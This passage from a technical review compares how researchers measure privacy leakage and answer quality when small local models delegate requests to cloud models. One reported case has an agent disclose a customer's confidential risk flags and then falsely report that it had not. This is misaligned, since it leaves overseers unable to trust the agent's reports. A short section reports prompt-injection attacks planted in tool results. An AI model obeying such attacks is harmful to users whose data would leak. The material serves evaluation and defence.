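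The main problem with a strict detector is missed leaks. Markers and patterns together have 18% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate, so they would give a measured leak rate of 5% when the true rate was about 27%.

The correction has its own uncertainty. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with 90% recall, a 30% false positive rate and a reported rate of 30%, bringing the confidence interval below 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited test cases.

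Researchers who use one set of labelled examples for several systems also assume that the judge makes the same errors on each. That is doubtful for privacy tools, since one may leave names intact and another may replace them with vague descriptions. *PrivAct* (2026), for example, takes its leak judge from an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, and cites the 92% accuracy measured there on 153 examples.

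### From one segment to a whole run

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their leak rates as lower bounds because the judge misses 7.4% of leaks, but in this argument they don't account for false alarms, which raise the measured rates. As an illustration, correcting their figures directly for both errors raises the share of runs that leaked in agent-to-agent messages from 68.8% to 72.2%, but lowers the share that leaked in final outputs from 27.2% to 25.3%. On this calculation, only the 68.8% figure is a lower bound.

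The direct correction also applies error rates for segments to leak rates for runs. A run counts as leaked if the detector flags anything in the channel. If a run contains ten clean segments and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or 39%. At the judge's other reported false positive rate, 6.2%, it would be 47%.

Recall also rises for whole runs, though by less. If one of the ten segments leaks, the detector flags the run 95.8% of the time, because it either catches the real leak or raises a false alarm on another segment. With a run-level false positive rate of 39% and recall of 95.8%, an observed rate of 68.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 53%.

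These assumptions are probably too pessimistic. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the detector flagged agent-to-agent messages in only 28.1% of runs, which is less than the 39% that false alarms alone would produce. It flagged 3.3% of that model's final outputs, which is below the 4.8% expected from a single clean segment. Either the detector produces fewer false alarms on this model's text, or its false alarms tend to fall in the same runs.

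A human review gives better evidence. An expert checked 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94. If 94% of detected leaks are real and the detector finds 93.4% of all leaks, the true number is 0.94 / 0.934 times the detected number, which is almost the same. Given the uncertainty in the review, the true number could be about 6% lower or 5% higher than the detected number. This calculation is also only illustrative, because it counts leaks rather than runs. It suggests that the reported rates may be roughly right, but it doesn't show that they are lower bounds.

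### The Singapore and Korea tests

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds and preparing for new employees, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each agent. An LLM judge then read the full record of each run and checked it against 5 to 15 criteria written for that task.

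The institutes made these criteria as factual as they could. They asked whether any email disclosed an API key (a password-like code that gives software access to a service), rather than whether any email disclosed sensitive information. The judge looked at what the agent had put in the email, because agents' own accounts were unreliable. One agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on the customer's account, then reported that it had not revealed them.

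Human reviewers checked a 10% sample of the runs. For the Singapore runs, they agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria (99.3%), but on only 91.7% of whole runs. These figures fit three disagreements in three different runs, since 10% of 360 runs is 36. For the Korean runs, they agreed with the judge on 95.6% of criteria. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in their workplace benchmark, where the judge agreed with people on 95.5% of attributes and 92.0% of tasks. Agreement on single attributes therefore doesn't establish how accurate a case-level leak rate is.

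Most of the disagreements in the joint study were about how to apply a criterion rather than what had happened. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the sensitive data in them, but it read only the titles. The judge gave it a pass for keeping the data out of the summary. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never seen the data.

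The institutes exclude criteria that don't apply. One agent met 227 of the remaining 283 safety criteria (80.2%) on the Korean tasks in the Korean environment. Counting the 67 excluded criteria as passes would have raised its score to 84.0%.

Scores for whole runs were much lower than scores for single criteria. Across the two sets of tasks and the two environments, the agents met 80.0% to 100% of the safety criteria, but only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs met every criterion for both safety and correctness. Judge errors matter more for whole runs, because a single wrong verdict can change a run's result. Baek and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can approximate human judgement when the criteria are specific and factual, but people still need to check its verdicts when the stakes are high or the criteria need interpretation.

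## How is task performance measured and set against leakage?

Some tasks have a result that software can check. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) uses exact accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly, for multiple-choice medical questions. Yuan and colleagues use task success, the share of tasks that an agent completes, for their airline and retail tasks.

Most chat requests have no single right answer, so researchers have an LLM judge rate the replies. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate replies to PUPA requests from 1 to 10. It gave its own replies an average of 8.66 and those of Gemma 4, a small local model, 8.64. On a subset of the requests, a second judge, Claude Sonnet, gave GPT-4o's replies 5.95, compared with 8.60 from GPT-4o itself. Claude Sonnet also rated Gemma 4's replies lower than GPT-4o's. Ratings from different judges are therefore not comparable,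 and GPT-4o may rate so generously that it hides a real difference between the two models.

### PAPILLON's pairwise test

Li and colleagues compare each of the system's replies with the one ChatGPT or GPT-4 gave in the original conversation. They ask the LLM judge whether reply A is at least as good as reply B, then swap the replies and ask again, because LLM judges can favour a reply for its position. The quality score is the share of requests on which the system's reply does not lose the comparison.

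| Is the system's reply at least as good as the target? | Is the target at least as good as the system's reply? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 (win) |
| Yes | Yes | 1 (tie) |
| No | No | 1 (contradiction, counted as a tie) |
| No | Yes | 0 (loss) |

Only one of the four combinations counts as a loss, so an inconsistent judge raises the system's score. A judge that always answered yes would give every system 100%, and one that tossed a coin for each answer would average 75%.

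Li and colleagues checked this test on 50 pairs of replies, each with one from Llama 3 8B and one from the original conversation. Five or seven people compared each pair. When the judge scored Llama's reply 0, people preferred the original 70.8% of the time. When the judge scored it 1, people preferred Llama's reply or called a tie 65.4% of the time. These percentages fit 17 of 24 pairs and 17 of 26, so people disagreed with the judge on 16 of the 50, or about one in three.

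Li and colleagues conclude that the metric is generally valid, but their check against human judgments is weak evidence for small differences in score. PAPILLON's quality score is 85.5%, and its local model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores 81.5% alone, a difference of nine or ten replies on 237 requests. At the rate of disagreement found in the check, people would dispute about 76 of the judge's verdicts on each system.

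A judge's errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. In the check, the judge rated 26 of Llama's replies at least as good as the originals, and people rated about 24 that way. But the errors may not cancel equally for two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes two models whose true accuracy on a set of maths questions differed by 0.3 percentage points. In one judge's raw verdicts, the less accurate model was ahead by 4.6 points.

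Even a large gap in task performance can depend on which model judges it. Ryu and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 answering alone with P2Skill, their system in which the same local model handles part of each request and rewrites other parts for the cloud. On 200 requests, P2Skill scored 11.2 points below the local model with GPT-4o as judge, but 10.2 points above it with Claude Sonnet. Neither 95% interval included zero. Claude Sonnet had helped write P2Skill's instructions, so it may favour the system's results.

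### The baselines a result needs

A quality score of 85.5% means little without knowing what simpler arrangements achieve. Li and colleagues' results include three such baselines.

| System | Quality | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only: GPT-4o-mini gets the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Redacted: GPT-4o-mini gets the request without the listed attributes | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local-only: Llama 3.1 8B answers alone | 81.5% | 0% |
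| PAPILLON, using both models | 85.5% | 7.5% |

The cloud-only baseline measures how well the strong model performs with all the information, and the redacted baseline measures how much performance is lost by deleting private details. The local-only baseline measures how well the user can do without sending anything. PAPILLON scores 8.3 points higher than redaction but only 4.0 points higher than the local model alone, and the user accepts 7.5% leakage in return for that 4.0-point gain. Li and colleagues leave the local-only score out of their main comparison and report it only in a later test of different cloud models.

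Delegation would normally be expected to gain at most the difference between the local-only and cloud-only baselines. Here that difference is 6.7 points, and PAPILLON recovers 60% of it. In Ryu and colleagues' ratings for Gemma 4, the difference was 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, so by that measure there was almost nothing to gain from the cloud.

Huang and colleagues call local-only answering the floor and the cloud model the ceiling, but results can fall outside that range. In their tests, PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B averaged 70.7, below the local model's 74.0, because its medical accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 60.7% for the local model alone. Li and colleagues found a result above the ceiling when GPT-3.5-turbo was the cloud model. PAPILLON scored 83.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.3% on full requests, presumably because the local model was better than GPT-3.5-turbo.

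Baselines with the same name can also differ. In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026), the cloud model working alone does not receive the private context. It scored 38.7 on a medical benchmark, while a much smaller local model with the context scored 50.1. This difference reflects the value of the context more than either model's ability.

Scores also depend on the target reply used for comparison. Huang and colleagues compare replies with the cloud model's own reply to the full request, so their cloud-only baseline scores 100% on general requests by construction. In Li and colleagues' results, the cloud-only baseline scores 88.2% because the target is an older reply from a different model.

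### Reading a leakage-accuracy plot

Researchers often plot each system as a point, with leak rate on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The upper left is best because leakage is low and accuracy is high there. One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier.

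These are some of Yuan and colleagues' results on the airline tasks, with leak rates under their strictest privacy policy. The first and last rows come from runs without privacy protection, and their leak rates follow from where the model runs.

| System | Task success | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone on the device | 49.3% | 0% |
| PAAC | 64.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with pattern-based masking | 66.7% | 49.9% |
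| PRISM, which adds noise to private values | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| PAPILLON, adapted to use tools | 54.7% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the full request | 88.7% | 100% |

PAAC completes more tasks than PRISM and PAPILLON and leaks less, so it dominates both. Qwen3-4B alone also dominates PRISM. Gemini with masking completes slightly more tasks than PAAC, so PAAC does not dominate it. Yuan and colleagues' statement that PAAC "dominates the Pareto frontier" is therefore too strong for this benchmark.

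However, the 2.7-point difference is small. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, and the standard deviation across three trials was 4.3 points for PAAC and 2.5 for Gemini with masking. Ryu and colleagues partly account for chance when comparing methods. In their rule, one method dominates another only if it is better on leakage or quality by a margin whose 95% interval excludes zero, and its measured result on the other metric is no worse.

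A system on the frontier may still be a poor choice, because randomly splitting tasks between two other systems can do better. For example, a device that sent a random 49.9% of the airline tasks to Gemini in full and the rest to Qwen3-4B would leak about 49.9% of the private attributes and complete about 69% of the tasks, which is slightly better than masking every request. On the plot, all such mixtures lie on the straight line between the two baselines. PAAC is well above this line, since a mixture with the same leak rate would complete only 55.5% of the tasks. PAPILLON also does better than random mixing in Li and colleagues' results, with a quality score of 85.5% against 82.0% for a mixture that leaks as much.

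### Scores that combine privacy and utility

A single score makes ranking easy, and software that tunes prompts automatically needs one. For each request, PAPILLON's tuning tries to maximise

(quality − leakage + prompt form) / 2

Quality is 0 or 1, leakage is the request's leak rate, and prompt form is 1 if the text sent to the cloud is a proper prompt, for instance one with no introductory remark. Dividing by 2 doesn't affect the ranking.

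The formula gives equal weight to a good reply, a well-formed prompt and the protection of every attribute in the request. A good reply to a well-formed prompt that leaks everything therefore scores (1 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. A good reply also scores 0.5 if the prompt leaks no attributes but isn't well-formed because it begins with a stray remark.

The formula can therefore give a system a higher score even when it leaks more. With Llama 3.2 1B as the local model, tuning raised PAPILLON's quality from 41.2% to 58.0% and its leak rate from 27.8% to 39.3%, so quality minus leakage rose from 13.4 to 18.7. On this measure, Llama 3.1 8B alone scores 81.5 and PAPILLON with that model scores 78.0. Li and colleagues use the formula only for tuning and report quality and leakage separately.

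*Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu et al., 2026) scores results on PUPA by averaging quality with one minus leakage, which gives the same ranking as quality minus leakage. Its prompt-tuning method, ReAPO, scored 91.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini, which could mean anything from 82.8% quality with no leakage to perfect quality with 17.2% leakage.

Ryu and colleagues instead multiply each request's 1-to-10 rating by the share of its identifiers that stayed private, then average the products over the requests that contain identifiers. These are their PUPA results with Gemma 4 as the local model. Presidio+GLiNER is a pair of recognisers that replaces private details with placeholders.

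| Method | Leak rate | Quality preserved | Average rating | Privacy-quality product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio+GLiNER | 22.8% | 45.2% | 7.42 | 5.61 |
| P2Skill | 15.6% | 69.0% | 7.55 | 5.61 |
| PAPILLON | 78.8% | 87.0% | 8.61 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 alone | 0% | 87.7% | 8.64 | Not given |

Presidio+GLiNER and P2Skill have the same product, although P2Skill leaks less and preserves quality on far more requests. The product is based on ratings and leaves out the pairwise test, on which the two methods differ most. It also gives each request equal weight, whereas the leak rate pools all identifiers. Good protection sometimes comes with a bad answer, as on the 60 of 600 requests where P2Skill sent nothing to the cloud and returned an empty reply.

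The product also penalizes leaks less when the answer is poor. If a reply with no leaks is rated 10, exposing a tenth of the identifiers lowers the score as much as losing one rating point. If it is rated 5, exposing a fifth has the same effect. Yet a leaked diagnosis seems no less serious because the advice was bad. The comparison also depends on where the rating scale starts. If ratings ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the tie would become a narrow win for whichever method protects a smaller share of identifiers. Ryu and colleagues say that they have not validated the weighting and that they added the product after seeing the results.

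Ryu and colleagues treat the product as undefined when Gemma 4 answers alone, because it sends nothing, and this removes the strongest competitor from the ranking. The formula would still give a value, since full privacy multiplies the rating by 1, and they use it that way in a detailed breakdown of another benchmark. On PUPA, Gemma 4 alone would score about 8.6, compared with 5.61 for P2Skill. They acknowledge that local-only answering dominates P2Skill, and they do not claim that P2Skill is more useful.

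### What a weight commits its user to

Many combined scores have the form utility − *w* × leakage. The weight *w* is how many points of utility the user would give up to avoid one point of leakage. PAPILLON's tuning formula sets *w* to 1.

In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the choice of weight decides which version of a system scores higher. The full system first lists the private details in a request, then removes or replaces them, and restores them in the reply. Without the first step, utility rose from 65.5% to 82.0%, and leakage rose from 52.6% to 71.6%. Utility therefore gained 16.5 points for 19.0 points of extra leakage, so the version without the step scores higher whenever *w* is below 0.87. Liu and colleagues attribute its higher utility to missed private details, not to a better trade-off.

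A fixed weight also sets the same trade-off between leakage and task performance for every user. Someone who wants a cover letter may not mind revealing an employer's name, but a patient may refuse to reveal a diagnosis no matter how much it would improve the answer.

Another approach is to set a limit on leakage and maximise utility within it. Huang and colleagues train a local model to rewrite requests, and give it the lowest possible reward, −1, if a rewrite leaks any unnecessary private detail. Otherwise the reward depends mainly on how much of the necessary information the rewrite keeps. This avoids having to set an exchange rate between leakage and utility but, like a case-level leak rate, treats one leaked detail the same as ten. The training also didn't eliminate leaks, as 8.0% of the trained model's rewrites of general requests still leaked something.

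Reporting several operating points lets readers apply their own weight or limit. Liu and colleagues report one mode that favours utility and one that favours privacy. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* varies the privacy weight and plots the resulting curve. A hospital that tolerates at most 5% leakage can use such a curve to find the best utility within that limit, but it can't do this with a single score such as 5.61. Each point still needs an uncertainty estimate. Dumitrescu and colleagues average five runs and give confidence intervals, because they found that single runs on small benchmarks can be misleading about which method is better.

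## What happens when a local model delegates everyday requests to a remote one?

Everyday requests include rewording an email, drafting a cover letter and disputing a bank charge. A small local model can attempt most of these alone, so delegating them is worthwhile only if the remote model improves the answer enough to justify the information leaked.

PAPILLON, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, handles each request in three steps. The local model reads the request and writes a new prompt that should contain no private details. The remote model answers that prompt. The local model then reads the remote answer alongside the original request and writes the final reply. The local model has different instructions for each of its two steps, and Li and colleagues tuned these instructions automatically on 300 requests from their PUPA benchmark.

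One user wanted a cold-call script that included his name and his courier company's name. The local model asked the remote model for a script in which the caller introduces themselves and their company. The remote model could write this without either name, and the local model could add both afterwards.

Another user asked for a rewording of a message telling a colleague that the cheapest and quickest way to collect some equipment was to send an Uber. The local model instead sent the remote model a prompt about how to ship sensitive electronics safely, and the final message recommended a carrier such as FedEx or UPS. Nothing leaked, but the result contradicted the user's message and scored zero for quality. Li and colleagues call this a classic failure of PAPILLON on rewriting tasks.

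### A four-point gain over answering locally

In PAPILLON's best configuration, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, delegation raised the quality score from the local model's 81.5% to 85.5%, with 7.5% leakage. The direction of this 4.0-point difference is uncertain. If the two scores came from independent samples of 237 requests, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +11 points. Both systems answered the same requests, so the actual interval is probably narrower.

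Using a stronger remote model improved quality only slightly. Li and colleagues sent the local model's prompts, unchanged, to other remote models. Quality was 83.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo, 86.0% with GPT-4o and 87.4% with GPT-4-turbo, which is 2.3 to 5.9 points higher than with the local model.

The choice of local model made a much larger difference. With Llama 3.2 1B, PAPILLON scored 58.0% and leaked 39.3%, and with the 3B version it scored 60.9% and leaked 24.9%. The models that most needed the remote model's help were also poor at writing requests that protected private information. Larger models did not always leak less, though. Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, scored 85.3% but leaked 27.4%, more than Llama 3.2 3B. It protected people's names better than nationalities or company names, and it protected details about the user better than details about other people, such as those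 mentioned in a text the user wanted translated.

PAPILLON consults the remote model on every request, even those the local model could answer well. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) point out in *Beyond Direct Identifiers* that the local model could be more selective about which requests it delegates.

### Which details the remote model needs

PAPILLON instructs the local model to protect privacy but doesn't specify which details the remote model needs. Huang and colleagues base *Need to Know* on whether the task needs each detail. For example, a request for hiking snacks needs to mention a peanut allergy, but a request for a Python script that renames files doesn't. They therefore label two sets of details in every request: those the task needs, and sensitive ones it doesn't.

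The benchmark's 3,167 requests consist of 2,217 general ones and 950 medical exam questions with irrelevant personal details added. For most of the general requests, software selected a task and some personal details, and specified which details the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the selection into a natural message. GPT-4o then used the message alone to sort the details into needed and unneeded, and the researchers kept the message only if this sorting largely matched the original.

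The general set also includes 345 real requests from WildChat. GPT-4o-mini selected only 656 candidates for these from about 50,000 messages, so the benchmark contains far more needless disclosure than ordinary chat does. A system that removes such disclosure therefore has more opportunity to help on the benchmark than in ordinary chat.

Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to rewrite requests. A rewrite that reveals any unnecessary sensitive detail gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward is

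(share of necessary details kept)^α × brevity factor

where α is between 0 and 1. An exponent below 1 gives extra credit for the first few details. If α were 0.5, for example, keeping one detail out of four would earn 0.5 instead of 0.25. The brevity factor stops the model from padding a rewrite to include more details. It is 1 up to a target length and then falls, reaching 0.37 at twice the target.

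Both parts of the reward were necessary. Removing the privacy penalty raised the share of general rewrites that leaked an unnecessary detail from 8.0% to 49.7%. Removing the reward for necessary details cut leakage to 3.3%, but it also cut the share of necessary details kept in medical questions from 71.0% to 29.9%.

They then tested the rewriter with three local models, which wrote the final replies, and GPT-4o as the remote model. General scores come from PAPILLON's pairwise test, and medical scores are exact accuracy.

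| Local model | General, alone | General, delegated | Medical, alone | Medical, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.8% | 89.5% | 34.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.9% | 95.3% | 47.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 94.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

Delegation improved every score. The 17.7-point gain for the smallest model overstates the benefit, because a device that can run the 3B rewriter could also answer with a 3B model. For the two larger models, the general gains were 5.4 and 7.1 points, slightly more than PAPILLON's original 4.0.

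Training the rewriter made little difference on general requests. PUFT, an earlier method that only gives the local model instructions, scored 96.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B and leaked information in 7.6% of rewrites. The trained rewriter scored 95.3% and leaked in 8.0%. On medical questions, the trained rewriter was clearly better. It reached 62.0% accuracy and leaked in 4.2% of rewrites, while PUFT reached 49.0% and leaked in 20.3%.

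These leak rates exclude private details that the task needs. One user asked how to tell a partner that their father has schizophrenia, and mentioned being out of work and using up their savings. The rewriter removed the job and the savings but kept the schizophrenia, since the advice depends on it. Huang and colleagues' measure gives this rewrite a leak rate of 0%, but counting all three details would make it 33%.

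### How much leakage a good answer is worth

*Privacy-R1* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows a system to reveal private details when this improves the answer enough. The system splits the request into sentences without rewriting them, and a small trained network, the router, sends each sentence to either the local or the remote model. The local model then combines the results. The router processes the whole request before assigning any sentence, so it can account for a "she" in the last sentence that refers to a patient named in the first.

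The router first learns a cautious rule, which is to keep every sentence with a private attribute on the device. It then learns by trial and error from this reward:

reward = task gain − λ × (leak rate)²

The task gain is 1 if an LLM judge rates the final reply at least as good as a target reply, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for leakage is λ × (leak rate)², where λ is a weight. If a request would have a task gain of 0 without leakage and 1 with some, leaking is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 1, which means the leak rate must be below 1/√λ.

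Hui and colleagues trained routers with five values of λ and tested them on 204 medical requests, to which GPT-5 had added invented names, dates, clinics and record numbers. The local model, Qwen2-7B, scored 60.1% alone, and the remote model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 91.5% with the full requests. The second column below follows from the formula, and the other two are their results.

| λ | Highest worthwhile leak rate | Quality | Leak rate |
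|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 71% | 89.6% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 45% | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 32% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 22% | 79.2% | 1.2% |

Raising λ from 1 to 20 cut leakage by 14.3 points and quality by 10.9. Between λ = 1 and λ = 5, quality fell by about half a point for each point of leakage avoided, but between λ = 10 and λ = 20 it fell by 1.3 points. Even at the strictest setting, the system scored 19.1 points higher than the local model alone.

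Squaring the leak rate in the penalty is meant to prevent severe leaks. A linear penalty is the same whether a system leaks half the attributes in each of two requests or all the attributes in one. With a squared penalty, the complete leak is penalized twice as much as the two half leaks together. Hui and colleagues found that more than 80% of the attributes leaked in 16.2% of requests with the linear penalty and 1.1% with the squared one, or about 33 requests against 2. Quality was almost the same, at 88.1% and 88.4%.

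The formula alone doesn't explain this result. If λ was 5 in both versions, the penalty for leaking 80% of the attributes would be 4.0 in the linear version and 3.2 in the squared one. Both are far more than the 1 point available for a good reply, so neither router should have learned to leak that much, and the linear penalty should have discouraged it more. The difference may partly reflect how the training went, but one comparison isn't enough to tell.

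On PUPA, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, Hui and colleagues report 86.1% quality and 4.5% leakage. That quality score is 4.6 points above the 81.5% that Li and colleagues measured for the local model alone. Hui and colleagues give the local model's own score as 71.8%, which would make the gain 14.3 points, but they probably used the wrong figures as their baseline. Li and colleagues report 71.8% for PAPILLON with this model before tuning, and the local-only scores that Hui and colleagues give for three other models also match PAPILLON's untuned scores.

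### When the local model does better alone

Ryu and colleagues tested local-only answering as a serious competitor. Their system, P2Skill, gives a local model four sets of instructions, which they call skills:

1. Split the request into sub-tasks and flag any that contain private details.
2. Label each sub-task according to whether the local model can handle it or whether it needs an answer at all.
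3. Paraphrase flagged sub-tasks to remove private details before they go to the cloud.
4. Combine the results and put the user's details back.

Ordinary software routes each sub-task using the flags and labels. It also blocks any paraphrase that still contains a recognisable format, such as a phone number. Unflagged sub-tasks go to the cloud unchanged, even if the local model could handle them. Claude Sonnet revised the skills using statistics about their failures. The researchers selected the versions that leaked least on a separate set of requests, within limits on side effects such as skipped sub-tasks.

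The main test used 600 PUPA requests with GPT-4o as the cloud model. Before the final evaluation, Ryu and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses: P2Skill with Gemma 4 as its local model would preserve quality on more requests than Presidio+GLiNER, than PAPILLON with Llama 3.2, and than Gemma 4 alone.

The first two predictions held. P2Skill preserved quality on 69.0% of requests, compared with 45.2% for Presidio+GLiNER and 24.2% for PAPILLON with Llama 3.2, and it leaked less than any existing method that sent text to the cloud. The third prediction failed, because Gemma 4 alone preserved quality on 87.7%. The local model preserved quality on 148 requests where P2Skill didn't, and P2Skill did so on 36 where the local model didn't, a difference far too large to be chance. The local model also did better alone in tests with the other two models.

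| Local model | Quality preserved, alone | Quality preserved, P2Skill | P2Skill leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (e2B) | 87.7% | 69.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 84.3% | 68.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 60.2% | 28.3% |

The result for Llama 3.2 depends on the judge, since Claude Sonnet reversed it on a subset of requests. For Gemma 4, both judges preferred the local model alone.

Part of P2Skill's loss with Gemma 4 came from 60 empty replies. In these cases, the first skill dropped the user's instruction and kept only the text the instruction referred to, and the second skill then labelled that text as needing no answer. If Gemma 4's own answers had replaced the empty replies, P2Skill would have preserved quality on 78.5% of requests, still 9.2 points below the local model.

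Paraphrasing seems to account for some of the remaining loss. Ryu and colleagues tried a simpler version that keeps a whole request on the device if any part of it is flagged and otherwise sends it to the cloud unchanged. With Gemma 4, this version leaked 11.3% of identifiers, less than P2Skill. GPT-4o rated its replies 8.68 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.55 for P2Skill and 8.64 for Gemma 4 alone, though the difference from Gemma 4 alone was too small to distinguish from chance. With Llama 3.2, the simpler version scored 7.80, a clear gain over 7.33 for the local model alone, but it leaked 19.7% of identifiers. The researchers designed the simpler version after seeing some test results, so it needs a new test.

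Most of the leaks with Gemma 4 came from details that the first skill failed to flag. In the first of three runs, 230 identifiers reached the cloud, only 63 of them solely through paraphrases. In an invented medical request from another benchmark, Gemma 4 removed a patient's name, Mia, before consulting the cloud and restored it in the reply. In a second invented medical request from that benchmark, Llama 3.2 failed to flag a patient's name, Lily, and it went to the cloud unchanged.

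### When delegation pays

Delegation can be worthwhile only when the remote model handles the request noticeably better than the local one. When GPT-4o rated replies on PUPA, the remote model's lead was negligible over Gemma 4, 0.69 points over Qwen 3.5 and 1.33 points over Llama 3.2. P2Skill's replies scored below the local model's in all three cases, so it did not benefit even from the larger gaps.

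Delegation must also improve quality enough to justify the leakage. PAPILLON's 4.0-point quality gain came with 7.5% leakage, so delegation is worthwhile only for a user who would give up less than about 0.5 points of quality to avoid one point of leakage. For Privacy-R1 on PUPA, that limit is about 1 point, using the corrected baseline. On its medical requests at the strictest setting, the limit is about 16 points, so even a very cautious user might accept the leakage. Much of that difference comes from the weaker local baseline, 60.1% instead of 81.5%.

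Ryu and colleagues caution that they did not select requests beyond the local model's ability. Their result therefore shows that P2Skill is a poor choice for a typical mix of chat requests, but does not show how it would perform on harder ones. *Ask Without Telling* restricts delegation to tasks the local model can't reliably solve alone.

Broader comparisons also suggest that many requests don't need a remote model. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of personal AI systems, found that local set-ups matched cloud accuracy on four of eight benchmarks and lost 3.2 percentage points but cost much less. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), the best single local model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly answered almost three quarters of single-turn chat and reasoning queries, but it is far larger than the models in the delegation tests and wouldn't fit on most people's devices. Local models handled chat better than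 reasoning, and technical subjects such as engineering more often needed a frontier model.

These four delegation studies also used old remote models, mainly GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini from 2024, while P2Skill's Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are from 2026. A current frontier model might give better help, particularly on difficult requests, but there may be little room for improvement on simple tasks like rewording an email.

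## Does the trade-off change when agents use tools or need expert knowledge?

Small local models handle most everyday chat well, so delegating it to a remote model gains little. They fall much further behind on tasks that need several tool calls or specialist knowledge. In tests without privacy protection, Yuan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B completed 37.7% of a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop and answered 43.0% of medical exam questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.6% and 73.7%. Delegating can help more on such tasks, but using tools also creates more ways for private details to reach the remote model.

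### New private values at every step

A chat request usually contains all its private details from the start, so a sanitizer can deal with them once. An agent collects more private details as it works. When it looks up a booking, for example, the airline's database may return the passenger's date of birth and payment method, which were not in the request.

Tool calls also need exact arguments. A cover letter still makes sense if "a logistics company" replaces the employer's name, but a booking system can't find a reservation from a vague description or a code with one wrong character.

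PAAC deals with both problems by leaving the planning to the cloud model and keeping the real values on the device. It works in a loop:

1. The local model lists the private values in the request, and ordinary software replaces them with placeholders.
2. The cloud model reads the placeholder version and chooses the next tool call.
3. The device puts the real values into the call and runs the tool.
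4. The local model reads the result, notes the key findings and comments on whether the step worked.
5. The device replaces the private values in these notes and sends them to the cloud model, which plans the next step.

The loop ends when both models mark the task as complete, or after ten steps. The local model then writes the answer from its own notes, which contain the real values.

In one airline task, the cloud model doesn't need the passenger's reservation code. She believes she bought travel insurance with reservation PEP4E0. The cloud model requests the reservation details using the placeholder order_ids_1, and the device runs the lookup with the real code. The record shows no insurance, and the airline's rules forbid adding it after booking. When the cloud model tries to transfer her to a human agent, the local model flags that as a rule violation too.

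The software never deletes an entry from its table of placeholders, so a value it has replaced once stays hidden even if the local model later fails to detect it. But a value that the local model never detects goes to the cloud unchanged. This checking took the local model about 47 seconds per airline task on an Apple M4 Pro chip.

Attackers can also plant instructions in tool results. Yuan and colleagues tried eight such attacks on three sets of short questions, and none caused more than 0.2% leakage. The most effective attack imitated the local model's instructions. On puzzles about family relationships, the local model rejected this attack in only 15.7% of cases, but the names were already in the table, so the software kept replacing them.

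### What protection costs on tool tasks

The main tests used 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 20 tasks sampled from GAIA, with three trials of each. The four privacy levels run from P0 (no protection) to P3 (the strictest).

The table compares PAAC with Gemini 3 Flash using pattern-based masking. Masking also inserts placeholders, but it finds private values with format rules and named-entity recognition instead of a language model. Columns P0 to P3 give the share of tasks completed.

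| System | P0 | P1 | P2 | P2 leak rate | P3 | P3 leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: PAAC | 84.7% | 79.3% | 64.7% | 5.6% | 64.0% | 15.7% |
| Airline: Gemini with masking | 88.7% | 83.3% | 64.0% | 47.4% | 66.7% | 49.9% |
| Retail: PAAC | 89.8% | 87.7% | 69.3% | 5.6% | 58.5% | 16.2% |
| Retail: Gemini with masking | 59.6% | 59.9% | 31.3% | 21.8% | 28.4% | 51.5% |
| GAIA: PAAC | 58.3% | 45.0% | 23.3% | 20.2% | 31.7% | 20.0% |
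| GAIA: Gemini with masking | 48.3% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 16.8% | 23.3% | 15.1% |

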